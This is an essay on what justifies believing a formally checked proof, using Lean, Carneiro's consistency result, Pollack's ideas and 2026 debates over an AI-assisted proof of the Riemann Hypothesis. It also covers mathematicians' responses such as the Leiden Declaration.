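Suppose Lean has accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and all four premises hold. If the theorem were false, some positive integers would satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and Lean could check that equation by calculation. Lean could then prove both the theorem and its negation. The first premise rules this out, so the theorem is true.

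The same reasoning works for any claim that a single finite calculation could refute, and mathematicians have shown that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to such a claim. It doesn't work for the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no single calculation could refute that. A consistent system can prove false claims of the second kind, so the reader also has to believe that the axioms are true.

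| Premise | What supports it | What one reader can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is consistent | A translation into set theory, and long experience with set theory | Almost nothing |
| The checker follows the logic | Separately written kernels, tests and soundness proofs | Read a small checker or write one |
| The run took place as reported | Published files, fingerprints and logs | Repeat the run |
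| The statement has the intended meaning | Expert reading, test cases and known consequences | Read the statement and its definitions, with enough mathematics |

The chance that at least one premise fails is no greater than the sum of the four individual chances, whether or not the failures are independent. If a reader puts the chance of failure at one in a million for the logic, one in 1,000 for the checkers, one in 10,000 for the run and one in 100 for the statement, the total is at most about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the statement. These numbers are invented, but a reader who has looked only at the list of checkers has probably examined the wrong premise. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once, which leaves out the statement.

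### Consistency relative to set theory

Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, proves that Lean's logic is consistent if a certain set theory is. Nobody has proved the logic consistent outright. Carneiro's proof translates Lean into sets. Each type becomes a set, and each proof object becomes an element of the set that represents its statement. That set has one element if the statement is true and is empty if it is false. Every rule of the logic respects this translation, so a proof of `False` would be an element of the empty set, which is a contradiction in set theory.

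Carneiro used ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, plus the assumption that certain very large sets exist. Lean sorts its types into an endless series of universes, each containing the one before. In his model, the set that represents a universe must be too large for the operations of ZFC to build from smaller sets. Set theorists call such a size an inaccessible cardinal, and ZFC cannot prove that one exists (unless ZFC is inconsistent). Any single proof uses only finitely many universes and so needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

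Any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must use some assumption that Lean cannot prove. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, which shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. One could prove the consistency of Carneiro's set theory in a stronger theory, but someone who doubted the weaker theory would hardly trust the stronger one. Even if a system did prove its own consistency, the proof would not be evidence that the system is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one.

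Confidence that the axioms of ZFC are consistent comes from experience, since mathematicians have used them for about a century without finding a contradiction. Ordinary published proofs also rest on set theory, so doubts about its consistency give a reader little reason to prefer a proof on paper to a formally checked one.

### Reading the checker instead of the proof

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asked how someone could come to believe Fermat's Last Theorem after receiving only computer files. He holds that a person believes something only through an experience of understanding it, which a long formal proof does not provide. He argues that a reader can instead understand the checker. Someone who has read a simple checking program line by line, and seen that it applies the rules of the logic correctly, has a reason to believe whatever it accepts.

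Reading the checker instead of the proof only helps if the checker is shorter. Pollack repeats a remark by the computer scientist J Moore that, for years, a sceptic of the early prover NQTHM would have done better to read all its proofs than its code, because the code was longer. The Riemann Hypothesis library now has about 3,500 times as many lines as nanoda, the independent checker for Lean. Other systems have even smaller kernels, and Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* puts HOL Light's at under 500 lines.

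Pollack admits that his plan does not fully succeed. The checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, which are too complicated to understand in the same way. Engineers can prove theorems about these layers, but those proofs also need a checker, which raises the same question of trust. The whole system ultimately relies on a physical machine, and whether that machine behaves as expected is a question of physics. Machine-checked mathematics therefore depends on empirical knowledge, whereas Pollack thinks informal mathematics does not. He adds that people who check proofs in their heads also rely on their memory and eyesight, but are not asked to justify doing so.

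In practice, hardware faults are a smaller worry than bugs in the checking program. Pollack finds it unbelievable that independent machines would make the same mistake, whereas a bug in the program gives the same wrong verdict on all of them. A kernel applies fixed rules and does not estimate what is plausible, so it does not share a language model's characteristic errors. This addresses a different worry, raised in the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, that one computer is checking another's work.

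A reader can settle the third premise by running the checker. Pollack objects to a proposal for cryptographic certificates that a tool has checked a theorem, because he thinks a checker should accept a theorem only after checking a proof of it. A digital fingerprint like Sutherland's identifies the file but does not certify anything about its contents.

For the fourth premise, Pollack thinks the reader's task is no harder than with an ordinary article, since journal readers must also understand what a theorem means. That seems too optimistic for Lean, which defines 1/0 as 0, a convention no journal article would use without warning. Pollack also foresaw mathematicians stating new conjectures formally from the start, so that nobody would have to ask whether the formal version was the right one.

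### When the author stops mattering

None of the four premises is about who wrote the proof. If they hold, the theorem is true even if the author is careless, dishonest, a beginner or a language model. Similarly, if a program searches for a way to colour the numbers from 1 to n under some restriction and finds one, anyone can check the result. If it finds none, people have to trust the search unless the program also produces a certificate that it covered every possibility. Avigad describes how Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced such a certificate for a problem of this kind, so that others could check the negative answer independently.

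A reader can rely on an accepted proof without trusting its author only if someone else has specified the formal statement, or has read it along with every definition it depends on. Someone other than the author must also run the check, with precautions like comparator's.

If the same model writes both the statement and the proof, the reader still has to trust the model about what the statement means. The model's report that its file compiled without errors is also generated text and may be a hallucination. Running the file would reliably show whether it compiles.

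Readers also have to trust whoever makes a claim about a proof if Lean does not check that claim. News outlets repeated Alpöge's statement that his written draft had more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge called the figure a joke three days after the announcement, and that the draft has about 60,000 pages. The joke does not weaken the case for the theorem, because nobody had relied on Alpöge's word for that.

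OpenAI's Yang–Mills result is a more serious case. The committee of physicists has since released the Lean code, but not the written proof. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the Millennium Prize Problem does not accept this kind unless the solver also proves further properties, such as the mass gap. If Woit is right, the announcement misleads anyone who reads nothing else, even if the Lean proof is valid.

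### What referees check

Peer review relies on the author much more than formal checking does. Few of the experts who referee a paper for a journal verify every line. In 1991 the mathematicians Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about objects called ∞-groupoids. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample, but could not point to the step in their paper that failed. By Voevodsky's account, it was unclear who was wrong because both sides had good reputations. He did not become certain that the theorem was false until 2013, by which time he had turned to proof assistants. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

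Nobody has a good estimate of how many published theorems are false. Errors can go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the Four Colour Theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Seven false theorems turned up in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, but most of them would be true with a trivial added assumption that an expert would supply without noticing. Small errors seem common, but errors that destroy an important theorem seem rarer, partly because other mathematicians use important theorems and run into trouble if they are false.

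Referees could manage with an unknown error rate when most submissions came from people who had checked their own work. Referees miss some errors, so accepted papers become less trustworthy as the share of wrong submissions rises. Journal editors already complain of a flood of plausible AI-written papers that turn out to be wrong, according to a press report quoted by Simanaitis (2026). In The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford warns that such errors will spread as people build new results on them.

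The Riemann Hypothesis allows an unusual comparison between formal checking and human review. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival draft of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The Lean community certified Alpöge's 17-million-line proof within a day. Understanding AI reported the following week that mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft. If they finish and find no error, they will have somewhat weaker evidence that the theorem is true than the Lean check provides, but they will know an argument for it. Referees also judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether it credits earlier work, which a kernel can't do.

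### Belief as a social process

The best-known objection to formal proof comes from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because it survives as people read its proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, generalise it and use it elsewhere, not because the proof is a chain of deductions. They were mainly disputing the hope of proving programs correct. Such proofs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody discusses them, so this process never begins. In a passage that Pollack quotes, they write that one must believe a machine-checked proof "as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

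In *surely you are joking*, Lipton (2013) says he believes that explaining a proof to others is one of the best tests of whether one understands it. He recalls that he often thought he had a proof until he tried to explain it.

Pollack accepts that belief in a proof depends on a community, but he argues that machine-checked proofs have one too. People can recheck a proof with other programs, review those programs and discuss whether the formal statement is right. Events since then mostly support him. Confidence in Alpöge's proof grew as people rebuilt the library and each checker finished. After the Collatz file, confidence in particular kernels fell and then recovered. De Millo and colleagues thought this kind of gradual belief was impossible for machine-checked proofs.

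Their argument still has some force, because in these cases the community discussed the checkers and the statement, but hardly anyone discussed the proof. People often find a false step in an ordinary proof when they try to extend its idea. A kernel makes such attempts less necessary for ensuring correctness, but it does not replace the new mathematics that people find through them.

Some philosophers and mathematicians also require that a person be able to survey a proof as a whole. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, replies that some formal proofs meet this requirement, since Mizar and Isabelle's proof language, Isar, were designed for writing proofs that people can read. He adds that getting a machine to accept a proof is much harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician. His first reply does not help with 17 million lines of Lean. Readers of that much Lean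 are closer to the situation that *Proof in the time of machines* (2023) anticipated, in which people treat verifiers as black boxes and believe the results without understanding how the verifiers work.

### Understanding as the aim

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing so. He thought the computer proof of the Four Colour Theorem was controversial because people wanted to know why the theorem was true and could not learn this from the computation. In his view, the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

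Thurston offered his early career as a warning. He quickly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject because they heard he was solving everything in it, although plenty remained to be done. His papers gave them results but not the way of thinking behind them. He later put more effort into teaching people the ideas and proved fewer theorems.

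Twenty-five mathematicians made a similar point about AI in an open letter of September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that they called problem-solving a "tool and proxy" for understanding and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground. Tao had said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to prove it.

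One reply is that a verdict is useful even when nobody understands the proof. Many theorems in number theory assume the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that a correct proof confirms a large body of these results at once (in Alpöge's case, those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions). People who want to explain a proof can also start out knowing that it works. Woit notes that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanatory documents based on it. But no kernel checks those documents, so readers have to treat them like any other prose by a model.

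Neither reply refutes Thurston. He could accept that the theorem is certain and still say that mathematicians have most of their work left to do. His claim is about the purpose of mathematics, whereas the four premises concern only whether a statement is true.

### Three positions in 2026

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) tries to keep both aims. Sixteen researchers published it on 2 June, and it has since gained 4,445 signatories and endorsements from the International Mathematical Union and the Mathlib Initiative. The researchers value proofs for both certainty and understanding. They ask authors to supply formal proofs where feasible, but hold that responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors". They recommend that journals keep peer review and consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in automated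 results. They also recognise the fourth premise as a weak point, listing the translation between formal and human versions among the places where errors go unnoticed.

Alpöge's release met only part of this standard. Its checkers are open to anyone, which fits the declaration's principle that verification should not depend on proprietary equipment. But the release did not include a human description of the argument.

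The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), founded in September, goes much further: its members promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish mathematical text that models have generated. Its *Members* lists 808 people, of whom 532 also do their research without AI models. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* later put the total above 1,000.

In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that AI companies put technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It also states that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. Gödel's theorem and human fallibility make this true of every substantial proof, so it is not a special objection to this one. The complaint about accountability is stronger. A checker can let readers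 accept a theorem without relying on its author's competence, but it cannot answer questions about the argument or take responsibility for a misleading announcement. The association also objects that scientists must entrust their research to machines that companies control. This applies much more to finding such proofs than to checking them, since volunteers and academics wrote several of the checkers.

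Leonardo de Moura and Terence Tao favour having Lean check results before people spend time on them. Tao told Scientific American in 2024 that he can work with hundreds of people he has never met because Lean verifies their contributions, so he doesn't need to trust them. De Moura applies the same reasoning to models, which produce work faster than anyone can review it. If one manuscript in ten is right and a careful reading takes a week, reading everything takes ten weeks for each correct result, compared with one week if people read only what Lean has accepted.

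A proof that has been formally checked can still be explained afterward. Tao has warned that the mass release of results could harm mathematics, even though Lean had checked many of them. A company may lose interest once it has the certificate and leave the explanation to people who get little credit for it. The Leiden recommendation addresses this problem by having journals require a human account of the main ideas. A journal can then accept the Lean proof as evidence of correctness but refuse to publish until somebody has written that account.
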